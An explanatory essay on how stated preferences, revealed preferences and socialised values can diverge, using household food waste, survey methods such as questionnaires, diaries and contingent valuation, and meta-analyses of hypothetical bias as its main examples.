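# Why what people call wasteful can differ from what they do: stated preferences, revealed preferences and socialised values

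## What are stated preferences, revealed preferences and socialised values?

Economists and psychologists find out what people value mainly by asking them or by looking at what they choose. The two methods often give different answers, and waste is a good example. The members of a household of four might call throwing food away wrong and tell an interviewer that they waste very little, yet fill a bin each week with soft vegetables, stale bread and rice that nobody finished.

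A researcher who only interviewed the family would conclude that it cares about wasting food, while one who only looked in the bin might conclude that it cares rather little, or cares more about something else. Either researcher could be wrong. The family may misjudge how much food it throws away, say what it thinks it ought to say, or mean something narrower by "waste" than the researcher does.

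### Stated, revealed and normative preferences

A stated preference is a preference that a researcher infers from what a person says, such as a rating, a ranking or a hypothetical choice. If the parents tell an interviewer that they would pay a little more for smaller packs, a researcher can infer a stated preference from that answer. A revealed preference is a preference that a researcher infers from what a person chooses, given the options, prices and beliefs attributed to them. Because the inference depends on those beliefs, the full bin is evidence that the family would rather cook generously than plan carefully only if the parents knew, when they shopped, how much would go uneaten. If they expected to eat the spinach, buying it is evidence that they like spinach and misjudged how much they would eat.

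Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, describe a weakness of each method. Real choices have real consequences, but the circumstances in which people make them tend to be correlated with traits that nobody has measured. Families that buy large packs may also have the least time to cook, so comparing their bins with other people's does not isolate the effect of the pack. In a survey, the researcher sets the circumstances and can ask about options that do not exist yet, but people do not always do what they say they would do.

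A person's normative preference is what is actually in their interest, judged by their own standards, and neither what they say nor what they choose necessarily shows it. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) begin with a simple case, a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla and so reveals a taste that everyone should respect. When a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, her choice may reflect confusion about risk as much as a taste for it, because workers surveyed rate their employer's stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. What people say is also an imperfect guide, since they can say things without acting on them, but Beshears and his co-authors think it would be strange to ignore what people say about their own interests. They cite American smokers, 70% of whom said they wanted to quit while they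 went on buying cigarettes.

The members of the household with the full bin might be better off buying less. Or they might be better off keeping a well-stocked fridge and letting some lettuce spoil, without feeling guilty, than calculating every evening how much food they need.

### Preferences and values

A preference ranks options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y", and contrasts it with words like "good", which evaluate one thing at a time. "Throwing food away is wrong" also evaluates only one thing, so it doesn't show what the speaker would give up to throw away less.

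A value is a standard that people use to rank options. The psychologist Schwartz (2022), whose theory sorts personal values into ten broad types, holds that values apply across many situations and that each person orders them by importance. Almost any action is relevant to several values, and the trade-off among them guides what the person does. When someone cooks for guests, for example, thrift may conflict with hospitality. Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, but tend to notice them when an action fits one value and conflicts with another.

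The family can therefore condemn waste and still throw things away without strictly contradicting itself. Its members may really value thrift but regularly put the children's appetites or an evening's rest first. However, the contents of their bin do contradict their factual claim that they waste little. Confusing that claim with the value they hold makes it easy to accuse them of hypocrisy too soon.

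The philosopher Daniel Hausman goes further and defines a preference, as economists use the word, as a judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. On his view, a person who has a preference has already taken thrift into account. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes this and argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of that kind. Whoever is right, an answer about a single value is not a preference between options until the respondent has weighed that value against the others.

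### Where the two approaches came from

Early theories of consumer choice explained what people bought by the pleasure they expected from it. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure, and that economists should make do with rankings. But a ranking is still in the mind. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and define preference by choice. The core of the idea, according to Hands in *The Road to Rationalization*, is that choices should be consistent, so somebody who chooses A when B is available should choose B only when A is not. An economist can check that from purchases and prices without asking the shopper. Later theorists worked out exactly which patterns of purchases fit some stable ranking.

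Samuelson's programme succeeded only in part. By 1947 he accepted that the old and new approaches could complement each other, as Isaac records in lecture notes on the theory, and most economists continued to think of preferences as mental. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that the name "revealed preference theory" covers a family of sharply different theories. But the habit of trusting choices lasted, and economists usually assume, as Beshears and colleagues note, that the preferences people reveal are also their true interests. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a firm consensus on this before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, when experiments began to show that choices shift with features of the situation that could hardly matter to anyone's welfare.

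Economists proposed surveys because some goods have no market. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, trace the proposal to Howard Bowen in 1943 and Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup in 1947. They wanted to value goods such as a more beautiful landscape or soil conservation, which nobody can buy a private portion of. Bowen thought voting was the closest substitute for buying, and a poll of a representative sample was a fair substitute for a vote. Samuelson again disagreed, pointing out in 1954 that people have a selfish reason to understate their interest in a good they will enjoy whether or not they pay for it. Robert Davis was the first economist to carry out the kind of survey Bowen had in mind, in a 1963 dissertation on recreation in the Maine woods. When he later compared a survey estimate with one based on what visitors spent to get to the site, the two were similar.

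That comparison is possible only where people visit. In 1967 John Krutilla argued that people may also value a wilderness they never intend to see, and what they buy reveals little about that kind of value. The sums can be large. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, a survey estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill, while a separate study estimated the direct loss from missed recreation at $4 million. Carson, who worked on the survey, treats the difference in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) as a measure of the value that behaviour doesn't reveal. Researchers sponsored by Exxon concluded that the survey method was unreliable, but a government panel cautiously supported it. Economists outside the field mostly continued to think that the gap between what people say and what they do disqualified the method, though Méango and colleagues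 think this attitude is now changing.

Wasted food does not fit neatly into either tradition. Food has a price, so researchers can study what people buy. But in many places households pay nothing extra to throw away another bag, and there is no market for relief from the guilt of doing so.

### Norms, socialised values and considered beliefs

What the family says and does depends partly on other people. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others do, and an injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict. The parents may be sure that every family on the street throws out leftovers, and also that those families would think less of them for doing it. Either belief may be mistaken. If families can't see into each other's bins, for example, they may underestimate how much their neighbours waste. In Schwartz's account, norms are also narrower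 than values, because they usually concern particular actions, such as scraping a full plate into the bin in front of the cook.

A socialised value is one that a person acquired from family, peers or culture, whether or not they have examined it. Suppose the mother and her brother both learned from a grandmother who had lived through rationing that they should finish what is on their plates. The brother clears his plate at family dinners but scrapes his leftovers into the bin at home. If his relatives stopped caring, he would stop clearing his plate at those dinners too. For him the rule is a borrowed norm, a socialised value that a person voices or follows only because others expect it.

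His sister has read about what it takes to grow food, has thought about the case for stopping when she is full, and knows that nobody would mind if she did. She still thinks that good food should not go in the bin. This is a considered belief, which is a value judgement that a person keeps after informed reflection and without social pressure, wherever it came from.

Her belief is as socialised as his, and came from the same grandmother. A socialised value can also be a considered belief, and probably many are, since people get most of their values from somebody. If values people were brought up with couldn't be considered beliefs, hardly anyone would have considered beliefs about waste or honesty. So we can't tell from a value's history whether it is a considered belief. We would need to know whether the person would still hold it after thinking it over, with no audience, and that is much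 harder to find out.

Some socialised values fit neither label. The father may clear his plate even when he eats alone, out of a habit he has never thought about and would drop after a few minutes' thought. Conformity is also hard to classify, because Schwartz counts it among the ten basic values. A person might decide, on reflection, that fitting in with the neighbours is worthwhile. That person's rule about leftovers is borrowed, since it would change if the neighbours' expectations did, but the belief in fitting in may be considered.

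### Why "wasteful" is a hard word to survey

Calling a household wasteful both describes how it uses things and condemns it. Zultan, Bar-Hillel and Guy (2010) observe in *When being wasteful appears better than feeling wasteful* that people often regard waste as immoral as well as costly. The question "How wasteful is your household?" therefore requires people to estimate their waste and judge themselves at the same time, and a low answer may mean either that they waste little or that they feel little guilt about it. "How many slices of bread did you throw away yesterday?" is a better question, although most respondents will still guess which answer makes them look good.

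The word "wasteful" also presupposes a purpose. Zultan and his co-authors point out that $500 is a wasteful price for someone who just wants jeans but may be a bargain for someone who wants Prada jeans. Similarly, a pot of rice for eight is too much if the aim is to feed four people, but may be about right if the aim is to make sure no guest leaves hungry. A researcher who weighs the leftover rice can't tell how much of it was waste without knowing the aim.

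It is also not obvious that the owner's aims should settle the question. Under one current definition, waste arises when people discard goods they do not want or find useful, so the consumer decides what counts as waste. Rawal (2022), in a doctoral thesis on consumer wastefulness, argues against this definition. Oddly, such a definition implies that a jar left unopened at the back of a cupboard for six years becomes waste only when somebody throws it out.

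The psychologist Hal Arkes, whose 1996 experiments are the classic ones on waste, gave the word "wasteful" two senses. People are wasteful if they spend more money on an item than necessary, or if they make too little use of an item they have already bought. Zhu and Feldman, who repeated three of his studies in *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (2025), call these overspending and underutilisation. In their example of overspending, a woman buys a single ticket to an amusement park because she plans only one visit, but then a friend invites her back. A season pass would have cost only slightly more than the first ticket, so paying for a second one feels like waste. Their example of underutilisation is a tax program that becomes worthless after a year because the law has changed.

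Avoiding waste in one sense can mean committing it in the other, because the cheapest option sometimes leaves something unused. In one of Arkes's scenarios, a cinema sells single tickets for $5 and a pack of three for $12. A man who wants to see two films buys two singles for $10, which wastes nothing in either sense. If the pack had cost $9 instead, buying it would have saved him a dollar but left one ticket unused. A household that needs two lettuces faces the same choice when three cost less than two.

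Time can take the place of money here. Zultan and colleagues describe a man who has prepaid for a full day's van hire. If he finishes moving house in seven and a half hours instead of seven, he gets more use out of the van but spends half an hour longer than he needed to.

After a purchase, too, the money can be wasted even if the goods are not. Koley and Reich's *Bought but never used* reports six experiments in which people who had failed to use something they had bought then cut their other discretionary spending. They did so even when they gave the unused thing away. Someone else could now use it, but the buyer's money was still gone. Two respondents can therefore give honest but opposite answers to the same question about waste if one is thinking of food and the other of money. When the family with the full bin says it wastes very little, it may mean that it bought its vegetables at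 half price.

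## How far do answers about waste differ from what people do?

The family with the full bin condemns waste, says it wastes very little, and throws food away every week. People tend to call any mismatch among these three a gap between words and deeds, but the mismatches have different causes.

Suppose a family says it threw out half a kilo of food last week, but the bin held two kilos. Perhaps it lied, forgot or never noticed, and we can't conclude anything about its values from the error alone. Now suppose it correctly says two kilos, regrets the waste, and throws out the same amount the next week. In this case, the family is acting against its own judgement. It may care about thrift but give more weight to something else, such as safety or convenience. Or it may be unable to do much about the waste, because it can't predict what a toddler will eat.

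So it makes sense to check the report first, before treating a full bin as a sign of low regard for thrift.

### The Garbage Project

In the early 1970s William Rathje, an archaeologist of the ancient Maya at the University of Arizona, taught a course in which students had to study modern material culture. Three of them independently chose garbage. *From Tikal to Tucson* reports that their coursework inspired the Garbage Project, which studied households because they are the most basic social and economic unit in both Maya and American cities. Schiffer recalls in *William L. Rathje* that Rathje hoped to record behaviour more accurately than interviews and questionnaires could.

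Student volunteers sorted household refuse from selected neighbourhoods and recorded every item, which let researchers compare the refuse with what people told interviewers. The researchers kept the households so strictly anonymous that they could not return a ring found in the rubbish. If anonymity means that researchers can match interviews and refuse only by neighbourhood, they can tell that people there underreport something but not which people do.

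People consistently reported less alcohol and junk food than their rubbish contained, and more fruit and diet soda. According to Phoenix New Times' *King of the Muck Rakers*, Rathje and his co-author Murphy called this pattern the "Lean Cuisine syndrome", after a brand of diet ready meals. They used "Good Provider syndrome" for the habit, among heads of households, of overstating how much food their families consume. Smithsonian Magazine's *Edible Dictionary* points out that Rathje did not explain why people do this.

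Poor memory alone should make people leave out foods, including fruit, so it can't easily explain why they reported fruit they hadn't eaten. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, explains this better. Which answers look good depends on the respondent's role, since a dieter is expected to eat less and a parent to feed the family more. People may also describe the diet they intend to follow.

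Most of this evidence concerns eating and drinking, so it bears on waste only indirectly. A father who overstates how much his family eats will probably understate how much it leaves uneaten, but that is an inference. Refuse analysis also has errors, which *Use of Household Refuse Analysis to Measure Usual and Period-Specific Food Consumption* (1984) compared with those of self-report. Leftovers fed to the dog or washed down the sink never reach the bin, and guests may have emptied some of the bottles in it.

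### Can three-quarters of households waste less than average?

In April 2014, Neff, Spiker and Truant surveyed 1,010 American adults online about food waste (*Wasted Food*, 2015). Their questions mostly used "discarding" instead of "wasting", to sound less judgemental. Of the respondents, 73% said they discarded less food than the average American household, 24% said about the same, and 3% said more.

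More than half of households can waste less than the average if the average is the mean, but not if it is the median. If nine households each throw out one kilo a week and a tenth throws out 11, the mean is two kilos and nine of the ten households are below it. The American answers could therefore be right, but only if waste were very unevenly distributed. If the 73% discarded half the mean and the 24% exactly the mean, the remaining 3% would have to discard about thirteen times the mean.

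Many respondents are therefore probably wrong about how their waste compares with other people's, but their mistake may be about how much others waste. To answer the question, they needed a descriptive norm, a belief about what most others do, and the news had supplied one. About 45% of them estimated that 40% of American food goes uneaten, a figure that often appears in news stories. It covers the whole food supply after harvest, including what shops lose. Someone who believes it and throws away a tenth of their food shopping will honestly conclude that they waste less than average.

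The respondents' estimates of their own waste don't look absurdly low either. About 13% said that they discarded nothing, 56% chose 10% of what they bought, 21% chose 20%, and the rest chose 30% or more. The average is around 13%, or a little more. Neff and colleagues put consumers' losses at 9.2% of average food spending. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of food and the second a share of money. The researchers also warn against taking the respondents' estimates literally, and they consider surveys the wrong tool for measuring waste.

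The survey shows that most people think they waste less than others do, so they may assume that a campaign about waste is meant for somebody else. Because the survey didn't measure what people threw away, it can't tell us whether they understate it.

### Questionnaires, diaries and scales

*A validated survey to measure household food waste* (van Herpen, van Geffen and colleagues, 2019) cites Delley and Brunner, who found a tenfold difference between what people thought they wasted in an average week and an estimate based on sorted waste.

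*Development and Evaluation of the Eetmaatje Measuring Cup for Rice and Pasta* (van Dooren, Mensink and colleagues, 2020) reports that an analysis of Dutch household rubbish in 2016 found 41.2 kg of solid food waste per person per year, or 13% of the food people bought. At that rate, a household of four throws out a little over three kilos a week. If the household underestimated its waste tenfold, it would report about 300 grams, which is a few slices of bread and a couple of spoonfuls of rice.

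Van Herpen and colleagues suggest this is because an average week is hard to imagine. People don't plan to waste food, so each spoiled lettuce seems like an exception to a normal week. They also name three general weaknesses of surveys: people are often unaware of how much they throw away, forget some of what they did notice, and may want to look good.

People's unawareness of how much they waste probably explains much of the gap between their answers and their behaviour. Giordano and colleagues found that households estimated substantially less waste than they recorded in their own diaries. The wish to impress researchers is a poor explanation for this difference, because people can understate their waste as easily in a diary as in a questionnaire. But that wish may well make both figures too low.

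Van Herpen's team designed a questionnaire to reduce all three problems. They tell people a week beforehand to pay attention to the food their household throws away. Then they ask about that week only. They go through about 25 kinds of food and request amounts only for those the household reports discarding. People answer in familiar units, such as a 50-gram serving spoon for fresh vegetables, described as half a leek or four mushrooms. An answer of "3 to 4 serving spoons" counts as 175 grams. To make people less defensive, the researchers suggest describing waste neutrally, as food that came into the house and was not eaten, and mentioning how common it is.

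| Method | What the household does | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| General questionnaire | Estimates a typical week | People can't picture a typical week and treat waste as exceptional |
| Past-week questionnaire | Recalls one announced week, in slices and spoons | Amounts still come out too low, and the announcement may change behaviour |
| Diary | Writes down what it throws away | Keeping it takes effort, so people drop out, and it draws attention to waste |
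| Sorted and weighed waste | Puts out its rubbish as usual | Sorting is impractical for large samples and misses food that never reaches the bin |

The past-week questionnaire matches diaries, photographs and kitchen caddies (the small containers in which households collect food waste) more closely than general questions do. It also more reliably distinguishes households that waste little from those that waste a lot. But it still considerably understates the amounts, and its developers recommend it only for comparing households or tracking changes over time. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, because any answer above six spoons counts as seven. A household that throws out a kilo of salad is therefore recorded as throwing out 350 grams.

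For comparisons, how much people underreport their waste matters less than whether they all underreport it by the same proportion. If every household reported a tenth of its waste, a researcher could still rank the households correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the most wasteful households also understate the most, and a before-and-after comparison can mislead if a campaign makes people more ashamed to admit what they waste.

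The Dutch measuring cup in van Dooren's paper shows why an independent measure helps. The Netherlands Nutrition Centre, which developed and evaluated the cup, gave away more than 1.6 million of them so that people would stop cooking too much rice and pasta. About four in five owners in a consumer panel were convinced it helped them waste less. Their opinion alone would be weak evidence, because people who accept a free cup may want to be polite about it. The centre also had data from the sorted rubbish of 130 households, in which waste of cooked rice and pasta seemed to be falling. This is more persuasive, although a fall over several years could have other causes.

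Surveys remain the usual method because they are cheap. For *Household Food Waste Patterns Across Groups* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues asked 1,066 American households in September 2024 how often they discarded food, and sorted them into three groups by their attitudes and shopping habits. The group they called "Younger Wasters", which cared less about the issue, reported wasting food 6.7 times a week, compared with about 4.5 times for the other two. People who care less may waste more, but they may also be less embarrassed to admit it, and the survey can't rule that out. Yang and colleagues also counted eggshells and coffee grounds as waste, whereas van Herpen's team exclude anything inedible, so the same household could appear more wasteful in Yang's study than in van Herpen's.

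### People who know and carry on

Some people know that they throw food away. In Neff's survey, 52% of respondents said discarding uneaten food bothered them a lot, and only 9% said it didn't bother them at all. More were bothered a lot by a dripping tap (72%) or by lights left on (57%). The reasons they most often agreed with for discarding food were worry about food poisoning and a wish to eat only the freshest food.

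These reasons suggest that people put health or pleasure ahead of thrift, but sometimes these values may not conflict. Someone who bins a chicken that has passed its date may no longer regard it as food, and so may not think of this as waste. Among respondents who composted, 41% said that discarding food didn't bother them because they composted it. What they do seems to match what they believe, which is that sending food to landfill is wrong but leaving it uneaten is not.

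The reasons people give aren't always the ones that matter most. *How Consumer Behavior in Daily Food Provisioning Affects Food Waste* (Janssens, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research on people who disapprove of throwing food away but also worry about eating old leftovers. Their behaviour was more closely related to the disapproval than to the worry. In the paper's own Dutch survey of 211 people recruited through social media, the main driver of reported waste was what people did in the shop, especially buying more than they needed. Chicken that is past its date may have been bought a week earlier, when the shopper may have been thinking about the price or planning a dinner that never happened, rather than weighing thrift against safety.

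People also have limited control over what their household wastes. Janssens and colleagues note that other members of the family may undo one person's good intentions, and that parents find it hard to predict how much their children will eat or who will be home for dinner. One person usually answers the survey, but the bin holds the whole household's waste. If a mother hates waste and her son never finishes his cereal, the contents of their bin are not good evidence about either of them.

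### Light bulbs in Saint Lucia

Questions about money pose a further difficulty because they often ask what people would do in future. The Caribbean island of Saint Lucia generated its electricity from imported diesel, and compact fluorescent bulbs use a fifth to a quarter as much electricity as incandescent ones. In *Contrasting self-reported willingness to pay and demonstrated purchase behavior* (2015), the policy researcher Travis Reynolds and three co-authors compared what islanders said they would pay for compact fluorescent bulbs with their actual purchases.

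The study covered 342 people, according to a summary by Williams, in *Don't rely on what customers say*. The researchers asked hardware-store customers how much they would pay for an efficient bulb, thanked them with a coupon for somewhere between 10% and 90% off, and tracked which coupons the customers used over the next month. Some 94% said that they would pay more for an efficient bulb. For half of the customers, the coupon brought the price below what they had said they would pay, yet only about a third of all customers bought one. (Williams also writes that 19% of those willing to pay a premium went on to buy. As worded, that can't be right as well, because even if everybody else had bought a bulb the total would be under a quarter.)

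That is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the choice is real. Once the researchers allowed for the size of the discount, the price each person had named also had no significant effect on whether they used the coupon, though a sample this small could miss a modest effect. Still, these answers did worse than the food-waste questionnaires, where people who report more waste do tend to have more.

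Price clearly mattered. *Energy Efficiency in Saint Lucia* (DeMos, Forman and colleagues, 2007) reports on fieldwork on the island in January 2007 that also used random coupons. Of the first 23 coupons that customers redeemed, 14 were for at least 75% off.

The other customers could have answered honestly and still been wrong, because they were predicting what they would do. Some may not have needed a bulb that month. Others may have named a price for a good bulb and then distrusted the ones on the shelf. In an earlier paper on the island, *Consumer preferences and willingness to pay for compact fluorescent lighting*, Reynolds, Kolodinsky and Murray (2012) found that people who had bought such bulbs before were not willing to pay more for them than people who hadn't, and suspected that cheap, poor-quality bulbs had put buyers off.

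Some people also forget to act on their intentions. Michelsen describes an American utility that hoped to sell 200,000 efficient bulbs in three months with coupons. When sales fell short, the company interviewed customers, and most said they had intended to use the coupon but forgot to bring it. This is another self-report, and a convenient one, but it is plausible. A forgotten coupon is weak evidence of how much its owner dislikes wasting electricity.

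Results look different when people can act straight away. J-PAL's *The Lightbulb Paradox* reports that 77% of survey participants in an American experiment in shops redeemed their coupons. The coupons raised the market share of efficient bulbs by only 10 percentage points, so many people who redeemed them would presumably have bought an efficient bulb anyway. Both using a coupon and failing to use one are therefore imperfect measures of what people value.

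### Answers that hold up

People can be quite accurate when the question is narrow enough. In the Saint Lucian fieldwork, nearly 63% of interviewees said they had heard of energy efficiency. The interviewers then asked them to explain it, and 85% did so accurately. A claim like this is easy to check, and people may be more careful if they expect a follow-up question.

People also seem to know what they waste better than how much. Whoever is in the kitchen notices what gets thrown out and why, but hardly anybody adds up the kilos. The Americans in Neff's survey thought they threw out more fruit and vegetables than anything else, and these are in fact the largest part, by weight, of the food the United States wastes after harvest. Dutch consumers say they waste food mainly because they cook too much. The sorted rubbish supports this at least for rice and pasta, almost all of which had been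 cooked.

People's answers also reflect differences between groups fairly well. In Neff's survey, 84% of people over 65 said they discarded less than average, compared with 71% of younger people, and parents were less likely to say so than people without children at home. Both differences agree with research that Janssens and colleagues summarise, in which waste falls with age and rises with the number of children. Some of that research also relies on self-reports, so the agreement is only moderate evidence that the answers are accurate.

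Experience helps with questions about money as well. Robert Davis surveyed visitors to the Maine woods about a trip they had already decided was worth making, and his result came close to an estimate based on what they spent to get there. The Saint Lucians had to put a price on a bulb that many of them had never bought, and then remember a coupon. The family with the full bin would probably answer inaccurately if asked how many kilos of food it wastes in a typical month, but fairly accurately if asked on Monday what happened to Sunday's rice.

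## How are values elicited by asking, and what distorts the answers?

Sorting the bin can confirm whether someone threw out rice on Sunday, but there is no similar way to check their answer about how much thrift matters. What a researcher learns from that answer depends on what respondents have to give up, at least on paper, to say that they care.

### Ratings and rankings

In a rating, the respondent scores one thing at a time. The mother in the family with the full bin might mark "I hate throwing food away" on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings are quick and work tolerably for comparing groups, but they don't require trade-offs. She can give a 7 to thrift, hospitality, food safety and a free evening. Americans told Neff and colleagues that a dripping tap bothered them more often than discarded food did, but they weren't choosing between the two and could be bothered a lot by both. People also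 use scales differently, so one person's 5 may express as much dislike as another's 7.

In a ranking, the respondent puts the items in order, so they can't all come first. If the mother puts food safety above hospitality, hospitality above thrift, and thrift above convenience, we learn an order that four ratings of seven would not have shown. We still don't know whether thrift is a close third or a distant one, or how much of one value she would give up for another. Somebody who ranks safety above thrift may well throw out a chicken that smells odd, but that doesn't mean she would throw out a whole fridge of food to avoid a one-in-a-million risk.

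Answering "Is this wasteful?" demands even less of a respondent than a seven-point scale. She can say yes without spending money or giving up a dinner party, and doing so puts her on the side of a norm that nearly everybody shares. Because "wasteful" already expresses disapproval, "waste is bad" is nearly true by definition, and a yes mostly shows how she uses the word.

People's answers about public spending can change when the question becomes more specific. In March 2023, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the federal budget. About six in ten said the government spent too much, but about six in ten also said it spent too little on health care, and similar shares said the same of education and of Social Security, the public pension. Some people must hold both views. The two can be consistent, since a person can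 believe that officials waste money within every programme and want the savings to go to patients. But a general complaint about spending is a poor guide to which programmes people would cut. Both kinds of question have the same defect, though, because people can easily say they want more money for schools if nobody mentions taxes.

### Asking for a price

Contingent valuation is a survey method that Bowen proposed and Davis first tried in the Maine woods. The researcher describes a good, such as a weekly collection of food scraps, and asks what the household would pay for it. Depending on the survey, respondents name a figure, pick one from a card, or say yes or no to a single price. In each case they have to weigh the collection against money, but they don't have to consider what else the money could buy unless the interviewer reminds them. A low figure may also mean only that the respondent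 is short of money.

The form of the question can change the answer a great deal. Researchers who valued better river flows in the Grand Canyon got an estimate of $91 from yes-or-no questions, $46 from payment cards and $32 from open questions. A similar gap appeared when other researchers collected actual donations for wind power. People who faced a yes-or-no request gave $86 on average, while people who chose an amount from a card gave $36. Many people seem to have no price in mind until somebody asks, and then work one out using whatever cues they find in the question.

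Answers also depend on whether people are buying or selling. In an early survey, American waterfowl hunters wanted $1,044 on average to give up a season's hunting, but would have paid only an extra $247 to keep it. Similar gaps appear in experiments with real money. A household might refuse to pay €2 a week for a scraps collection, yet demand much more than that to give one up.

### Choosing between described options

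In a choice experiment, respondents see a few options, each described by the same features at different levels. They pick one or none, without naming a price, and then do it again with a new set. Marketing researchers call this choice-based conjoint analysis.

Suppose the options are bags of salad that differ in size, price and whether they reseal. From many such choices, a researcher estimates how much each feature affects a bag's appeal, assuming that people usually pick the most appealing bag but sometimes deviate for reasons the researcher can't see. If a resealable closure adds 0.6 units of appeal and each extra euro takes away 1.2, the closure is worth 0.6 ÷ 1.2 euros, or 50 cents.

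A stated choice experiment forces more trade-offs than the other methods do, and it avoids some problems with data on real purchases. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) points out that in real markets it is often unclear which alternatives a shopper considered, and that features may vary too little to separate their effects. In an experiment, the researcher decides which alternatives people see and how much the features vary.

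However, respondents can only trade off the features that the researcher thought to include. The 50 cents is what people would pay for a seal, which they may want because they like crisp lettuce. To find out whether they would pay to avoid waste as such, the researcher would have to separate the two motives, for example by describing a bag whose leftovers the shop collects for animal feed. The choices are also hypothetical, because respondents don't actually buy the salad.

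### How large is hypothetical bias?

"Ask a hypothetical question and you get a hypothetical answer," the economist Scott wrote in 1965. Researchers have since run many experiments to measure this hypothetical bias, in which some people say what they would pay for a good and others, or the same people later, actually pay. Several meta-analyses have pooled the results.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both stated and real values. They kept 28, mainly those that had elicited both values in the same way and measured them in money, which gave 83 comparisons. The median ratio of stated to real value was 1.35, equivalent to saying you would pay €13.50 and then paying €10. The mean ratio was 2.60.

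The mean is so much higher than the median because of a few extreme results, one of them above 25. If five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 25, the mean is 6, although four of the five found an overstatement of 40% or less. The median is therefore the better guide to the overstatement in a typical survey, though the extreme results show that a survey can occasionally be very wrong.

Later meta-analyses cover more studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies and found that people overstated their willingness to pay by 21% on average. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 87 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual values of 1.41.

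| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Overstatement | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83, from 28 studies | Median 35%, mean 160% | Public and private |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115, from 77 studies | Average 21% | Private only |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462, from 87 studies | Median 41%, mean 111% | Public and private |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which average to quote. It is unclear whether the choice of goods explains the rest, with people exaggerating more about a clean lake than about a chocolate bar. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio is almost the same for private goods (1.41) as for public ones (1.39), and earlier meta-analyses contradict one another on whether private goods reduce the bias. The kind of private good may matter more. Schmidt and Bijmolt found larger overstatements for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people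 rarely buy and find hard to judge.

Murphy and colleagues also found that the overstatement grows with the amount. According to their model, people who say $10 would pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 would pay about half of that. One reason may be that budgets don't limit hypothetical payments. The finding suggests that the family's answer about paying a few cents more for smaller packs is more reliable than its answer about an expensive fridge that tracks expiry dates. This is only a tendency, though. Light bulbs are cheap, yet the prices that Saint Lucians named did not predict who would use a coupon.

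Meta-analyses seem to conflict outright on whether choice experiments reduce the bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when respondents made choices. Schmidt and Bijmolt tested a common belief in marketing that it is better not to ask for prices directly, and found the opposite. Indirect methods such as conjoint analysis overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Part of the conflict comes from labels, because a yes-or-no question about one price counts as a choice for Murphy and colleagues but as a direct question for Schmidt and Bijmolt. This can't be the whole explanation, because Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias* and found that choice experiments in particular reduced the bias.

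Hu warned in Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* that the "real" payments these studies use as a benchmark usually take place in an experiment, such as a classroom set up as a shop, and that people who know someone is watching may pay more than they would elsewhere. If so, the true gap between stated and actual payments is larger than the estimates.

Some recent experiments find no significant difference, on average, between real and hypothetical conditions for certain outcomes, such as how patient people are or how much risk they take. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that real stakes may still be necessary, because researchers usually want to know the effect of something, such as a label. Suppose shoppers who really pay give €3.00 for a plain loaf and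 €3.10 for one with a label saying that it would otherwise have gone to waste. Others, who only imagine paying, say €2.90 and €3.20. The average is €3.05 in both groups, so a simple test finds no hypothetical bias, yet imagined payment makes the label appear to be worth 30 cents instead of 10. When Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and something else, the bias in the average often differed from the bias in the effect, and sometimes the two had opposite signs. This matters a lot for studies of waste, because people may like to be seen to care about a label on rescued bread even when they give sensible prices for bread.

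### Wanting to look good

Social desirability bias is hard to measure. Psychologists often try to correct for it with a scale that measures how much a person generally wants to look good, by asking whether statements such as "I sometimes feel resentful when I don't get my way" are true of them. Someone who denies many such ordinary failings probably gives flattering answers to other questions too. But a meta-analysis of 29 studies found that scores on these scales correlate only weakly, between 0.06 and 0.11, with what people say about their environmental behaviour.

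Zhu, Greene and Dolnicar (2024), in *Should the risk of social desirability bias in survey studies be assessed*, examined whether to assess this bias separately for each behaviour. They surveyed Australian travellers about habits including whether they left food on their plates at holiday buffets. One group then completed a general scale of the tendency to give socially desirable answers. The other rated how society views each behaviour and how embarrassed they would be to admit to doing the wrong thing. Reports of leaving no buffet waste correlated at 0.24 with the general scale and 0.30 with the ratings of that specific behaviour. This suggests that people without a strong general tendency to give socially desirable answers may still misreport how much food they leave.

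Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the answers, and it needn't reflect bias. People who would be mortified to leave food at a buffet may really leave less. The researchers had no record of what anybody left, so they couldn't tell whether the answers were biased or accurate. *More than we thought*, by Mullick, van Herpen and colleagues, provides better evidence because it examines how far households underreport their food waste. A strong wish to look good increased the underreporting, and skill at estimating amounts reduced it.

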